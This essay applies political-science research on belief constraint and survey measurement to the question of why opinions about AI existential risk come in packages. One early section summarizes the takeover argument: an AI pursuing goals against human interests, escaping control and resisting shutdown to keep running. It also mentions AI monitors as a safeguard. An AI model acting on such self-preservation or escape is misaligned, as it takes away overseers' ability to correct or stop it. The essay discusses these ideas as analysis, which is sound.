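# Political belief constraint research as a precedent for analyzing AI risk worldviews

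## Political constraint and packages of AI risk beliefs

In political science, constraint is the strength of the ties among a person's beliefs. When constraint is high, one opinion predicts the others well. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, gave the example of an American who opposes the expansion of Social Security. That person is probably a conservative, and probably also opposes nationalizing private industries, federal aid to education and a sharply progressive income tax. These opinions form a package, a combination of beliefs that occurs together more often than chance would produce, even though a view on old-age pensions does not settle how a country should pay for its schools. Political scientists have argued ever since about why such packages form.

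Opinions about AI risk also seem to come in packages. *Against a General Factor of Doom* (Heninger, 2022) lists nine questions that bear on this risk, including how soon machines will match human abilities, how hard it is to teach a machine a value system, and how hard it would be to enforce rules on AI research. Heninger had the impression that many people's answers are correlated, even though a person could easily be optimistic about teaching values to machines, which is an engineering problem, and pessimistic about enforcing rules, which is a problem of government. He acknowledged that he had no good evidence for this correlation, and only a few surveys have examined it since. Political scientists have studied the same kind of puzzle for sixty years, so their theories and measurements are an obvious place to look for explanations and ways of testing them.

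### The premises of AI risk

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes two routes by which AI might cause human extinction. In the first, people might misuse AI or have an accident with it, for instance by creating a new, highly lethal pathogen. In the second, an AI system might pursue goals that conflict with human interests and escape human control. The literature focuses more on the second route, and the argument that it is a threat has several premises that a person can accept or reject separately.

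One premise concerns when, if ever, developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks, as humans do. A second is that such a system will have goals of its own, in the sense that it behaves as if it wants something, whether or not it has feelings. A chess engine, for example, defends its pieces and lays traps as if it wanted to win. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), this is all Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mean by goals in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A third premise concerns alignment, the problem of steering a system's goals so that it does what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares think solving it is far beyond present knowledge, because engineers create a model by training it and cannot predict its behaviour by inspecting the billions of numbers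 that training produces. A fourth concerns whether people could switch off a misbehaving system, since a system with almost any purpose has a reason to keep itself running. A fifth concerns whether companies and governments will act in time.

Kraus's review of the book shows that these premises can be accepted or rejected separately, since it raises two doubts and a reader could share either without the other. He writes that even if alignment fails, a misaligned system might not win, since laboratories could guard their models better and cheap AI monitors could watch the powerful ones. He also doubts that society will drift into the danger without reacting, because job losses, scams or attacks along the way might frighten governments into acting.

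People in the field often reduce their beliefs about AI risk to a single number, p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" may cover human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, and that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports guesses ranging from 0 percent (Yann LeCun) through about 50 percent (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100 percent (Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy).

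*The Economics of p(doom)* also splits the probability of catastrophe into four components. Suppose, as a simplification, that catastrophe requires four things to happen in turn, and give each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of catastrophe is then the product of the four. Someone who puts each at 50 percent gets about 6 percent, while reaching 95 percent requires an average of nearly 99 percent. A very high estimate therefore requires accepting every premise, but doubting just one is enough for a low estimate. The requirement for a high estimate would be looser if there were several separate routes to catastrophe. The arithmetic helps explain why pessimists hold these beliefs together, but not why a sceptic would reject all four premises at once.

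Participants in the AI risk debate sort one another into camps. *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, a forum post that describes itself as very oversimplified, distinguishes doomers, who often put p(doom) above 95 percent; worriers, whose estimates run from below 0.1 percent to above 90 percent; and dismissers, who think the risk should play no part in policy. It lists four reasons for dismissal, any one of which would be enough: AGI is very far away, it will arrive gradually enough for society to adjust, alignment will be easy, or the remedies are worse than the problem. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, instead describes two clusters of experts, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent, and remarks that online debate has begun to turn tribal. The essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument.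 They’re selling a worldview* treats the two sides as whole worldviews, in which values interlock with assumptions and ways of reading evidence. But naming a camp does not explain why its members' beliefs go together, and the political theory is more useful for that.

### Converse's theory of constraint

Converse preferred the term "belief system" to "ideology", which he thought too many uses had muddled. He defined a belief system as a configuration of ideas and attitudes whose elements are "bound together by some form of constraint or functional interdependence." A set of beliefs qualifies if some of them help to predict or change others, even if the beliefs are false, inconsistent or poorly argued.

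Converse distinguished static from dynamic constraint. Static constraint is how well an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes could predict their other attitudes, and researchers usually measure it with correlations across many people. Dynamic constraint is the probability that a change in one of a person's beliefs would psychologically require, from that person's point of view, a compensating change in another. A population can have a lot of static constraint and very little dynamic constraint. Suppose people who dislike taxes also dislike gun control, only because both opinions are common in the same towns. An observer could predict one opinion from the other very well, but a resident who came to support gun control would feel no need to reconsider taxes.

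When a conflict between beliefs forces one to change, the less central one changes. Converse's example is a voter who favours a policy, likes a party, and is pleased that the party favours the policy. The party then reverses its position. Once the voter can no longer deny the news, they can either like the party less or change sides on the policy, and the attitude they keep is the more central one. Central beliefs tend to be stable because peripheral ones change instead. A voter who never knew the party's position would feel no strain, since the two attitudes were never part of one system for that voter.

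Converse thought that social factors constrain a belief system more than psychological ones do, and that logic constrains it least, however logical the system seems to its holder.

Logic alone constrains political beliefs only in narrow areas. Nobody can consistently want the government to spend more, collect less revenue and improve its budget balance. But this constrains people only if they consider the three ideas together, and many do not. In Converse's day, Americans who favoured larger welfare services also tended to be more insistent on lower taxes. Thinking about related ideas together helps make beliefs more consistent. Converse cites an experiment by William McGuire, who scattered the propositions of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students without mentioning that any of them were related. When the students answered the questionnaire again a week later, their answers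 were measurably more consistent. Apparently, meeting the related ideas at about the same time was enough. Converse inferred that people who think about politics often should contradict themselves less than people who rarely do.

In most broad belief systems, however, the beliefs don't follow logically from one another. The Shakers, a religious community, required plain dress, celibacy, communal property and withdrawal from politics. Unlike the Amish, they prized machinery, and they put so much effort into labour-saving devices that they invented a prototype of the washing machine. Retreat from the world evidently implies no particular attitude to technology. Still, the elites who know such a system thoroughly feel that each part follows from the rest, and they often defend the connections by appealing to a higher value or a view of human nature and society. Converse called these appeals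 "crowning postures" and compared them to glue. In social Darwinism, for instance, premises about the survival of the fittest hold together many specific attitudes.

Constraint comes partly from people's positions in society. Converse expected that if a movement arose in the Catholic Church to bring priests closer to the life of modern workers, the lower clergy would support it and the higher clergy would be indifferent or hostile. The interests and information that go with a position shape several opinions at once, so those opinions correlate because they share a cause. People develop arguments to better justify the combination, and such arguments can be adapted to justify different ones. By the 1960s the American temperance movement seemed a logical ally of the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left, and its doctrines had justified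 that alliance equally well.

Converse's other social source of constraint is diffusion. Very few people in any population can shape scattered ideas into a credible whole. Everyone else receives the result in "packages" and comes to see it as natural because the connections are already stated. People do make small changes, suppressing one element and elaborating another. But even intelligent people who share a crowning posture will agree more closely on its specific implications if others supply them than if each person works them out alone.

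Diffusion depends on information, and Converse distinguished knowing *what* goes with what from knowing *why*. A person can hardly understand why two ideas belong together without knowing that people put them together, but the reverse is easy. He expected that most Americans knew that Communists are atheists only as a bare fact, like oranges being orange. He guessed, without survey data, that no more than a quarter would even try to explain it. People who understand the reasons can work out how a true believer would respond to something new. But reasons are complicated and hard to pass on, so knowledge of what goes with what spreads much further. The claim that "why" presupposes "what" applies best to people who receive a package of beliefs from others. Someone who works out a connection alone, as the few creative synthesizers must, discovers both together.

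Converse's famous conclusion from this was that information and constraint decline together from elites, the people professionally or intensely engaged in a subject, to the mass public, which is everyone else. Coppock and Green (2022) restate the thesis by contrasting members of Congress, whose opinions predictably reflect the left or the right, with ordinary voters, who mix liberal and conservative ideas. Converse added that political commentators tend to miss this because they spend most of their time talking politics with one another. Descriptions of AI risk camps are prone to the same mistake because they come largely from people inside the debate.

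### Reasoning, dispositions and social learning

Converse's theory and later research offer three explanations for why beliefs come in packages. People may reason from one belief to another. They may hold several beliefs because all of them express one disposition, meaning a lasting trait, value or habit of thought that existed before the beliefs it might explain. Or they may learn from others which opinions go together.

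These only partly match Converse's logical, psychological and social sources. By logic he meant strict logic, which rules out some combinations of beliefs. Most reasoning is looser, with one belief making another more likely or giving some reason for it. Converse classed this as psychological, though it is plainly reasoning. His crowning postures can fall under either heading, because a person who derives a view on welfare from a premise about the survival of the fittest is reasoning, while a person whose temperament makes both ideas attractive is not. Social position fits worst. A parish priest may favour reform because of what he sees every day, without having learned the package from anyone. His post is then a common cause of his beliefs, much as a disposition would be, except that it lies outside his head. Social influence can also work through pressure rather than learning, since a person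 may know the arguments and conform anyway. *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup, 2022) examines how far constraint comes from principled reasoning and how far from such pressure.

If reasoning holds an AI risk camp together, its members' beliefs should correlate strongly where an argument connects them and weakly elsewhere. A commenter on a forum copy of Heninger's essay, *against a general factor of doom*, argues that three beliefs ought to correlate heavily: the expected arrival date of AGI, the speed of "takeoff" (how abruptly AI then becomes far more capable), and p(doom). An early and sudden arrival leaves less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes. The commenter agrees that certain other gloomy views, such as the belief that institutions cannot coordinate, should correlate only mildly with these. Reasoning would also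 produce dynamic constraint, so someone who becomes convinced that AGI is many decades off should grow less worried without prompting from the camp.

Even so, people can disagree about the direction of a correlation. Christiano has argued that a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner, because moderately capable systems speed up research. The commenter accepts this effect but thinks a stronger one links slow takeoff to later AGI, because if AGI is hard to train, it will come both later and more gradually. To test the reasoning explanation, a researcher therefore has to specify in advance which argument the members of a camp accept.

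If a disposition is responsible, even beliefs with no bearing on one another should be correlated. The simplest version of this explanation is Heninger's "general factor of doom", in which a person first decides how bleak the outlook is and then answers every specific question accordingly. He got the idea from a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage and had little confidence in efforts to cut emissions were also more opposed to geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, although one might have expected them to be keener on a fallback. A reply in the forum discussion suggests a less psychological explanation, that experts who favour one remedy resist its competitors.

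Besides general gloom, another possible explanation is "conservative epistemology", which a commenter on *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* describes as a reluctance to draw strong conclusions from abstract theoretical arguments without more directly relevant data. This reluctance would lower a person's confidence in every premise that rests on theory, so it could explain why a sceptic rejects all four. If so, the sceptic should also be hard to persuade with abstract arguments on other subjects, and persuading them of one premise should not change their views on the others, because the reluctance would remain.

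If people learn their beliefs from those around them, the contents of a package would depend on whom they associate with. Two communities with the same evidence and similar temperaments could hold different combinations of beliefs. Newcomers should pick up a camp's positions after they join, and should be able to say which views belong to which side before they can explain why. If a prominent member changed position on one premise, followers should tend to change too, even those who had heard no new argument.

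Some findings would fit more than one explanation. Reasoning and social learning both imply tighter packages among the people most involved, who have had more time to think and to listen. A correlation between two premises is, on its own, compatible with all three explanations. The three can also operate together, and Converse's account of diffusion relies on all of them. In that account, a few people reason their way to a synthesis, which then spreads as a package among people already sympathetic to its crowning posture. An AI risk camp could form the same way. A reader with a taste for abstract argument might find a forum, absorb its positions, and only later work through the case for each, perhaps rejecting one or two.

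A camp member's ability to give good reasons for each connection among the camp's beliefs is weak evidence about how the connection arose, because the reasons may have come later. Converse observed that new political issues often have no obvious place on the scale from liberal to conservative. Elites on one side find some aspect of the issue that suits them and drift towards a position, their opponents drift the other way, and in time the alignment comes to seem logical. When British entry into the Common Market first came up, observers frequently predicted that Labour would support it and the Conservatives would oppose it. By the time Converse wrote, the parties had taken the opposite positions.

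## Measuring how tightly political opinions hang together

In 1956, interviewers from the University of Michigan asked a national sample of Americans what they liked and disliked about the two main parties and their presidential candidates. Converse and his colleagues sorted people by how broadly their answers seemed to show they understood politics. Only about 2.5 percent, whom Converse called ideologues, relied on an abstract standard such as the liberal-conservative scale. Another 9 percent mentioned such a scale but relied on it little or did not seem to understand it well. The largest group, 42 percent, judged the parties by what they would do for farmers, workers, business or some other group. Another 24 percent credited or blamed a party for good or bad times, or for a single policy that affected them. The remaining 22.5 percent mentioned no policy.

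In 1960, interviewers asked the same people which party was more conservative and what that meant. About 37 percent could give no meaning, and only 17 percent gave a broad one, such as an attitude toward change or the welfare state. Many of the others thought it just meant spending less money. One man in the study called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man, yet he felt strongly that private business should run housing and electric power. Converse thought the man would have answered differently if someone had told him what good Socialists were supposed to want.

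Smith (1989) argues in *The Unchanging American Voter* that the classification tracks how sophisticated people are about politics but does not identify distinct ways of thinking. Another objection is that people can have well-organized opinions without being able to describe how they are organized. Converse anticipated this objection and answered it by checking whether people's opinions predicted one another, regardless of how they talked about them.

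### The gamma coefficient and the 1958 comparison

In 1958, researchers put similar questions on seven issues to candidates for Congress and to a national sample of the public. Four were domestic: guaranteed employment, federal aid to education, the government's role in housing and electric power, and fair treatment of Black Americans in jobs and housing. The other three were foreign economic aid, military involvement abroad, and isolationism.

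Converse measured the tie between each pair of opinions with a statistic called gamma. To calculate it, take every possible pair of people who differ on both questions. A pair is concordant if the person who is more liberal on one question is also more liberal on the other, and discordant if that person is more conservative on the other. If C is the number of concordant pairs and D the number of discordant ones, then

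gamma = (C − D) / (C + D).

Gamma runs from −1 to 1 and ignores pairs of people who give the same answer to either question. A gamma of .53 means that about 77 of every 100 pairs counted are concordant and 23 are discordant. At .23 the split is about 62 to 38, and at zero it is 50 to 50. Converse's averages, which ignore the sign of each coefficient, were as follows.

| Opinions compared | Candidates | Public |
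|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | .53 | .23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | .25 | .11 |
| Two foreign issues | .37 | .23 |
| An issue and party preference | .39 | .11 |

Candidates' views on domestic issues predicted their views on foreign issues slightly better than ordinary people's views on one domestic issue predicted their views on another. Party preference was almost unrelated to the public's opinions on issues. The public also combined opinions differently from candidates, rather than just connecting them more weakly. Candidates who favoured federal aid to education tended to be internationalists in foreign policy, but Converse noted that for the public, assuming no connection between these views would have been more accurate than assuming the candidates' pattern.

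### Answers that change between interviews

Correlations across many people can miss connections among one person's beliefs. Perhaps people who pay little attention to politics have belief systems as tightly connected as anyone's, but each person's system is different, so no pattern appears in the combined data. Converse thought that if this were true, each person's answers should at least stay the same over time.

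The Michigan researchers interviewed the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, about thirteen in twenty people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten in twenty expected from coin flips. Converse estimated that about eighteen in twenty members of Congress would do so, though he inferred this from their voting records rather than from repeated interviews. The public's party loyalties were far more stable than its answers on any issue. Converse found this ironic because a party is supposed to be a means to the policies its supporters want.

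People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers just as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the 1958 answers would have been the better predictor. Converse found only one plausible simple model that fit this pattern. In this "black and white" model, some people have a fixed opinion and always report it, while everyone else has no opinion and answers at random. For example, if 30 percent of people had fixed opinions and the other 70 percent flipped coins, 65 percent would take the same side twice.

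Converse tested the model on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. He chose this issue because people who understood it were unlikely to change sides, and little had happened in those years to make them. The model fitted almost perfectly. It fitted the other issues somewhat less well, which he attributed to a small "third force" of people who had really changed their minds. He concluded that fewer than 20 percent of the electorate had a real opinion on the question about private business.

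He also recalculated the correlation between each pair of issues using only people who seemed to have real opinions on both. These correlations were closer to the candidates' than to the public's. Converse therefore attributed much of the gap between elites and the public to people answering questions on which they had no opinion, rather than to people whose real opinions clashed.

### The dispute over measurement error

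Random answers weaken correlations whatever causes them. The reliability of a question is the share of the variation in its answers that comes from lasting differences between people, as opposed to noise. If the noise in one question is unrelated to the noise in the other, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one question × reliability of the other).

Suppose two opinions have a true correlation of .60, and the question measuring each has a reliability of .50. The observed correlation is the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which is .60 × .50, or .30. Statisticians call this reduction attenuation. This formula applies to ordinary correlation coefficients and not exactly to gamma, but noise usually pulls gamma towards zero too. A survey of AI risk beliefs with one vague question about alignment and another about when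 AGI will arrive would have the same problem, and could make closely linked beliefs look loosely linked.

Critics of Converse asked whether the noise came from the people or from the questions. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the Michigan interviews and attributed the noise to the questions. His method uses three interviews to separate noise from real change. Noise weakens the correlation between any two interviews equally, however far apart they are, while real changes of opinion accumulate and weaken it more over longer gaps. Suppose the correlation between answers is .40 for every pair of interviews. If the question is equally reliable each time, its reliability is the correlation between the first and second interviews, times the correlation between the second and third, divided by the correlation between the first and third, which is .40.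 Dividing the observed correlation by this reliability gives a correlation of 1 between the underlying opinions, so they have not changed. The flat pattern that Converse attributed to people answering at random could equally mean that nearly everyone had a stable opinion and the questions measured it badly.

The answers alone may not show which of these is right. If 65 percent of people take the same side twice, as in the earlier example, and the public is evenly divided, the black and white model implies that 30 percent have fixed opinions and the rest answer at random. Alternatively, everyone might have a fixed opinion but report the wrong side about 23 percent of the time because the question is confusing. Both models predict that 47.5 percent of people will take the same side in all three interviews. They also predict the same frequency for every other sequence of three answers, so even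 a perfect fit to one model would not be evidence against the other.

Evidence about who gives the unstable answers is more useful. Converse looked for people who had brought up a particular controversy, such as race, without prompting, and found that their answers on that subject were much more stable, approaching the stability of party loyalty. He argued that a question cannot simply be a bad one if it works well for people who care about the subject. Achen found that the amount of noise in a person's answers had little to do with education or general interest in politics, although Converse's theory implies that the uninformed should be much noisier. These findings can be partly reconciled because Converse also found that different controversies engage different people, so someone with little schooling might have a firm view on race and a graduate might have none on foreign aid. General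 sophistication would then be a poor guide to who has a real opinion on a given issue.

Researchers can also reduce noise by asking several questions about the same opinion and averaging the answers, since random errors tend to cancel out. If a single question has a reliability of .50, the average of four equally good questions has a reliability of .80. In the earlier example, using four questions for each opinion would raise the observed correlation from .30 to .48, closer to the true .60. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, combined many questions within broad areas such as economic policy and moral issues. The more questions they combined, the more stable people's measured positions became, until they were nearly as stable as party loyalty. They concluded that the public had appeared incoherent largely because researchers relied on single questions.

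But averaging removes random noise whether it comes from a badly worded question or from a person who is wavering. Imagine a voter who leans slightly but steadily towards a larger role for government and has almost no settled opinions on particular policies. They answer each question according to whatever comes to mind, and give the liberal answer 60 percent of the time. On any one question, they will take the same side in two interviews only 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Yet over a hundred questions their score will nearly always be close to 60, which makes them easy to distinguish from someone who gives the liberal answer 40 percent of the time.

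Both sides could therefore be right about different things. A stable average of a person's opinions is good evidence that they have a general leaning, which may be enough to predict their vote. It is weaker evidence that they have a definite view on school funding. If a researcher has averaged their views on school funding and housing, the result cannot show whether the first constrains the second. This is one reason some researchers measure placement knowledge, meaning whether people can put the parties on the correct sides of an issue, instead of relying only on the stability of opinions.

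### Has constraint risen?

In the 1970s, several political scientists reported that the public no longer fit Converse's description. According to Smith, Bennett (1973) found an average gamma of .54 among the public's opinions on domestic issues in 1964 and .51 in 1968, compared with Converse's .23 in 1958. Ordinary Americans now seemed as consistent as the congressional candidates had been. Researchers credited the ideological Johnson–Goldwater election of 1964 and the turmoil of the decade, which they said made politics matter more to people. But nearly all of the increase happened between 1960 and 1964, when surveys found no rise in people's interest in elections or concern about the outcome.

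The survey questions also changed between 1960 and 1964. Interviewers had read people a statement, such as that the government ought to see to it that everybody who wants to work can find a job, and asked whether they agreed. In 1964 they also offered an alternative, that the government should let each person get ahead on his own. Support for government action on jobs fell from 63 percent in 1956 to 36 percent in 1964, even though Johnson, the liberal candidate, won by a landslide that year. Polls that kept their wording found no such shift to the right.

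The new wording could also affect correlations. Some people tend to agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads out, and others tend to disagree, whatever their views on policy. Gamma depends only on the order in which people fall along each scale, so this habit would do little harm if everyone shared it, but because it varies from person to person, it scrambles that order. Smith also describes two smaller problems. The new questions made it easier to decline to answer, which probably removed some people who would have guessed. They also left very few people in the middle. In 1956, 9.5 percent of the sample gave a middle answer on both the size of government and fair treatment of Black Americans, but in 1964 only 0.7 percent did. Because gamma ignores ties, this change can inflate it. But it was probably a minor cause, since consistency stayed high in 1972, after the surveys had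 adopted seven-point scales that filled the middle again.

Researchers later tested the effect of wording by giving the old and new questions to similar people at the same time. In Smith's account of these experiments, the new questions produced higher correlations in all four:

- Brunk (1978) gave one version or the other to 225 students in Iowa. The average gamma was .05 with the old questions and .48 with the new ones.
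- Petrocik (1978) found a smaller difference among students in California, .34 against .44.
- Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus (1978) questioned about 400 residents of Minneapolis and St. Paul. Five of the six correlations they compared were higher with the new wording.
- The polling organization NORC gave each version to about 500 people in a national survey in 1973. Among five domestic issues, the average was .33 with the old questions and .63 with the new ones, although wording made almost no difference to pairs that involved the Cold War or the size of government.

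Petrocik, one of the researchers who had reported the rise, thought part of it was real. He averaged the NORC results the way he and his co-authors had averaged the original surveys, and found that the new wording raised gamma by .15. The rise between the old and new surveys had been .28, so he attributed about half of it to wording and half to a change in the public. Smith rejects this because the issues themselves had changed by 1973. In 1960, for instance, a question about school integration concerned legal segregation in the South, but by 1973 it also brought to mind busing children between neighbourhoods in the North. An experiment conducted in 1973 therefore could not divide up the earlier rise so precisely. Smith concludes that constraint did not rise at all in the early 1960s. This goes somewhat further than the experiments allow, since they show only that the surveys are not evidence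 of a rise. Other measures of sophistication, including factual knowledge about politics, did not grow either, which strengthens his case.

The wording experiments also weaken Converse's original comparison. If better questions alone could greatly raise the correlations among the public's answers, the old questions must have made the public in 1958 look less consistent than it was. They may have done the same to the candidates, who answered comparable questions, so it is hard to know how large the gap between the two groups was.

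The evidence for a rise since the 1970s is better. Freeze and Montgomery's *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* (2015) used surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s that each interviewed the same people more than once. Its statistical model was designed to separate people's opinions from the effects of how they were asked. Preferences were surprisingly stable in all three periods, which supports Achen's side of the dispute. Ideological structure increased over time, and both patterns held among people at different levels of political sophistication.

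Kalmoe (2020), in *Uses and Abuses of Ideology in Political Psychology*, is much closer to Converse. He finds real ideological coherence in a minority of Americans and little or none in everyone else. A draft of the article puts that minority at the most knowledgeable 20 to 30 percent, based on surveys spanning five decades. Some of his measures combined several policy questions, so the result does not rest only on single noisy items. He also set a demanding standard, requiring an ideological orientation to be coherent, stable and strong enough to influence other things. The public as a whole could have become more consistent since the 1970s while most people still fell short of that standard. Even so, the two studies disagree about how much political knowledge matters, which is a modern version of the disagreement between Converse and Achen.

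### Three explanations for the same correlation

Even a perfectly measured correlation cannot show whether reasoning, a disposition or social learning produced it. In each of three hypothetical towns of 100 people, 40 people oppose both higher taxes and gun control, 40 support both, and 20 support only one, split evenly between the two policies. Gamma is .88 in every town. In the first town, people who opposed higher taxes reasoned that a government they did not trust with their money should not control their guns either. In the second, some people reject both policies because they have disliked being told what to do since childhood. In the third, people learned both positions from their party. Telling the towns apart requires other evidence, such as experiments that change one opinion and then measure whether the other changes too.

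A low correlation is ambiguous too. If everyone in a fourth town reasoned carefully from taxes to guns, but half of them thought that opposing one was a reason to support the other, their opposite inferences could cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero even though each person's two opinions were closely connected.

In one case from Converse's own data, a higher correlation did not reflect greater political understanding. He compared the public's answers on desegregating schools with its answers on fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing, and found a gamma of .57, far higher than any of the public's correlations in the main comparison. Among congressional candidates, the gamma for a similar pair of questions was only .31, although their question about schools was somewhat different. Converse thought that many ordinary people treated both questions as asking whether they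 liked Black Americans, while candidates were also thinking about the proper role of the federal government. Groenendyk and colleagues cite this as a case where Converse attributed consistency to prejudice rather than political awareness.

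## Reasoning from one belief to another

If reasoning connects a set of beliefs, changing a person's mind about one should also change what they believe about another. To test for this dynamic constraint, a researcher has to change one belief, or observe it changing, and then check whether the other changes too.

### Beliefs considered side by side

McGuire's experiment is early evidence that beliefs can affect one another in this way. Students who answered a questionnaire with syllogisms scattered through it were more consistent in their beliefs a week later. Simon and Holyoak (2002), in *Structural Dynamics of Cognition*, explain that stating one's beliefs on a complex subject exposes inconsistencies among them, and the beliefs then shift to reduce the conflict. McGuire imagined a loosely linked network in which a change spreads gradually to remote beliefs. But the students became more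 consistent without anyone arguing for a particular statement, so the experiment does not show a change in one belief leading to a change in another.

People also seem to draw inferences without being asked to. In *Effects of reporting beliefs in syllogistically related propositions*, 160 undergraduates filled in a questionnaire of statements of the form "X implies Y". It might include "A implies B" and "B implies C" but leave out "A implies C". Later the students had to say which statements had appeared. They were much more likely to mistakenly recognize a missing statement if they had reported their beliefs about the related ones, and exposure to the same concepts did not by itself explain this. Apparently they had inferred the conclusion and later mistaken it for something they had read.

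Simon and Holyoak found longer chains of adjustment in experiments where students judged an invented lawsuit. A software company called Quest sues an investor named Smith for libel, blaming its collapse on a critical message he posted online. The sides disagree on six points, including whether Smith acted out of spite and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not. Before hearing about the case, 48 students rated similar arguments as separate questions. Only two of the 21 correlations among the six points and the eventual verdict were significantly positive at that stage, compared with 20 after the students had reached a verdict. A similar shift occurred when the researchers only asked students to memorize the case, so the shift did not depend on having a decision to defend.

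In another experiment, some students read that Smith had a record of constructive criticism, and others that he had a record of libelling companies. This one fact shifted their views on all six points, including the newspaper comparison. It also influenced their views on a separate case about staff bonuses at an internet company, changing how much credit they gave the employees for the company's profits. Simon and Holyoak count six steps between Smith's record and that judgment.

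Smith's record is a poor reason to think the internet resembles a newspaper. Evidently, one belief can change another without any inference the person could defend, so dynamic constraint is necessary but not sufficient to establish the reasoning explanation. The students also had to consider every argument as part of one dispute, which people seldom do with political issues. They may do it with AI risk, where p(doom) serves as a kind of verdict. A person who had settled on a high p(doom) might start to find each premise more plausible because it fit that figure. This is speculation, but it would produce something like Heninger's general factor of doom even in people without a gloomy temperament.

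### Changing views of the Soviet Union

Real events sometimes change political beliefs more than an experimenter could. Peffley and Hurwitz (1992) tracked the foreign policy attitudes of the same Americans as US–Soviet relations changed abruptly during perestroika, Mikhail Gorbachev's programme of reforms. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green describe it as the only earlier study of such events that both addressed dynamic constraint directly and followed individuals.

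Following individuals is much better than comparing separate polls because it can show whether the people who came to trust the Soviet Union were also the ones who came to want fewer weapons. Separate polls can show only that both kinds of hostility fell across the country. But an event like perestroika can affect many opinions at once. A successful summit could make Americans trust Soviet leaders and, separately, convince them that new missiles were a waste of money. Both opinions would then change in the same people, even if neither influenced the other.

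This difficulty remains when we compare people who paid more attention to the event with people who paid less. After the Cold War, well-informed Americans wanted significantly less defence spending than before, while the views of the least-informed 60 percent or so changed relatively little. Informed people may have reasoned that the end of the Soviet threat justified a smaller budget, but they had probably also heard more politicians and journalists call for one.

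### Coppock and Green's test

To avoid these problems, Coppock and Green randomly gave some people information about one issue and then asked everyone about several. Their argument involves four variables:

- Z is the information, which bears directly on issue A.
- A is the person's attitude on that issue.
- B is the person's attitude on another issue.
- I is the person's belief system, which might be a broad ideology or something narrower, such as concern for small businesses. The researchers do not observe it.

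They make three assumptions. First, nothing else in the model influences Z, which random assignment guarantees. Second, the belief system can affect attitudes, and A can affect B, but neither effect runs in reverse. Third, if the belief system affects one of the two attitudes, it affects both, since otherwise it would be too narrow to count as a system.

These assumptions allow six arrows of influence: from Z to I, A and B; from I to A and B; and from A to B. The two arrows from I must be present or absent together, so there are five independent choices and 2⁵ = 32 possible diagrams. Coppock and Green define dynamic constraint as an effect of the information that passes through the belief system, from Z to I and then to the attitudes.

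Suppose the information (Z) changes attitude A but not attitude B. Then there can be no arrow from Z to B or from A to B. There also can't be a complete path through the belief system, because the effect would reach B. Only three diagrams remain, and none includes dynamic constraint. In all three, the information affects A directly. In one, the belief system shapes both attitudes, but the information does not affect the belief system. In the other two, the belief system influences neither attitude, and they differ only in whether the information changes the belief system.

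If both attitudes change, we can conclude much less. Seventeen of the 32 diagrams would produce this result, and in nine of those the belief system plays no part in the effect. For example, the information may have been directly relevant to B. An article about waste on the railways might also mention waste in hospitals, and readers could change their minds about hospitals without inferring anything from the railways.

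The definition excludes a process that most people would call reasoning, in which a person goes straight from A to B without involving a broader belief system. For example, someone who decides that a bridge is unsafe might also decide to oppose a bus route across it. Coppock and Green would not call this dynamic constraint, though it fits Converse's description. The difference does not matter when A changes but B does not, since that result also rules out a direct effect of A on B.

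Averages could still be misleading, because opposite inferences can cancel out, as they can in a correlation. One person persuaded that the railways waste money might want lower taxes, while another might want the money spent on hospitals.

### Four op-eds and three samples

The largest of Coppock and Green's studies used four newspaper op-eds. One criticized federal infrastructure spending, another called for a flat tax, a third attacked the government's health care for veterans, and the fourth defended Wall Street against regulation. All took the libertarian side and complained about government waste or interference in markets. A reader who learned from one of them that more than 57,000 veterans had waited at least three months for a doctor's appointment might well have started to doubt the government's competence at other things.

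Participants read one op-ed or none, then answered four questions on each of the four issues. Coppock and Green ran the experiment with 3,001 workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and with 2,181 elites, including congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance. After registering their plan, they repeated the experiment with 2,524 people from Lucid, a supplier of survey respondents. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary.

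| Sample | Correlation within an issue | Correlation between issues | Effect on the op-ed's own issue | Effect on other issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | .30 | .06 | .42 | .004 |
| Elites | .39 | .22 | .22 | .01 |
| Lucid | .12 | .00 | .245 | −.02 |

The elites had more static constraint than either sample of the public, as Converse would have predicted. But the op-eds changed opinions almost entirely on their own issues. Across the three samples, 39 of the 48 estimates of an op-ed's effect on its own issue were statistically significant. Of the 144 estimates for other issues, nine were significant, when chance alone would produce about seven, and none of the nine survived a correction for the number of tests. The researchers asked again ten days and a month later, in case people needed time to work out the implications, and found no delayed adjustment.

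Pooling the samples, Coppock and Green estimate that spillover was 1.4 percent as large as the direct effect, with a 95 percent interval from −8 to 6 percent. Vague questions are less of a problem here than in the older research on correlations, because random errors make the difference between the averages of two randomly chosen groups less precise but do not bias it.

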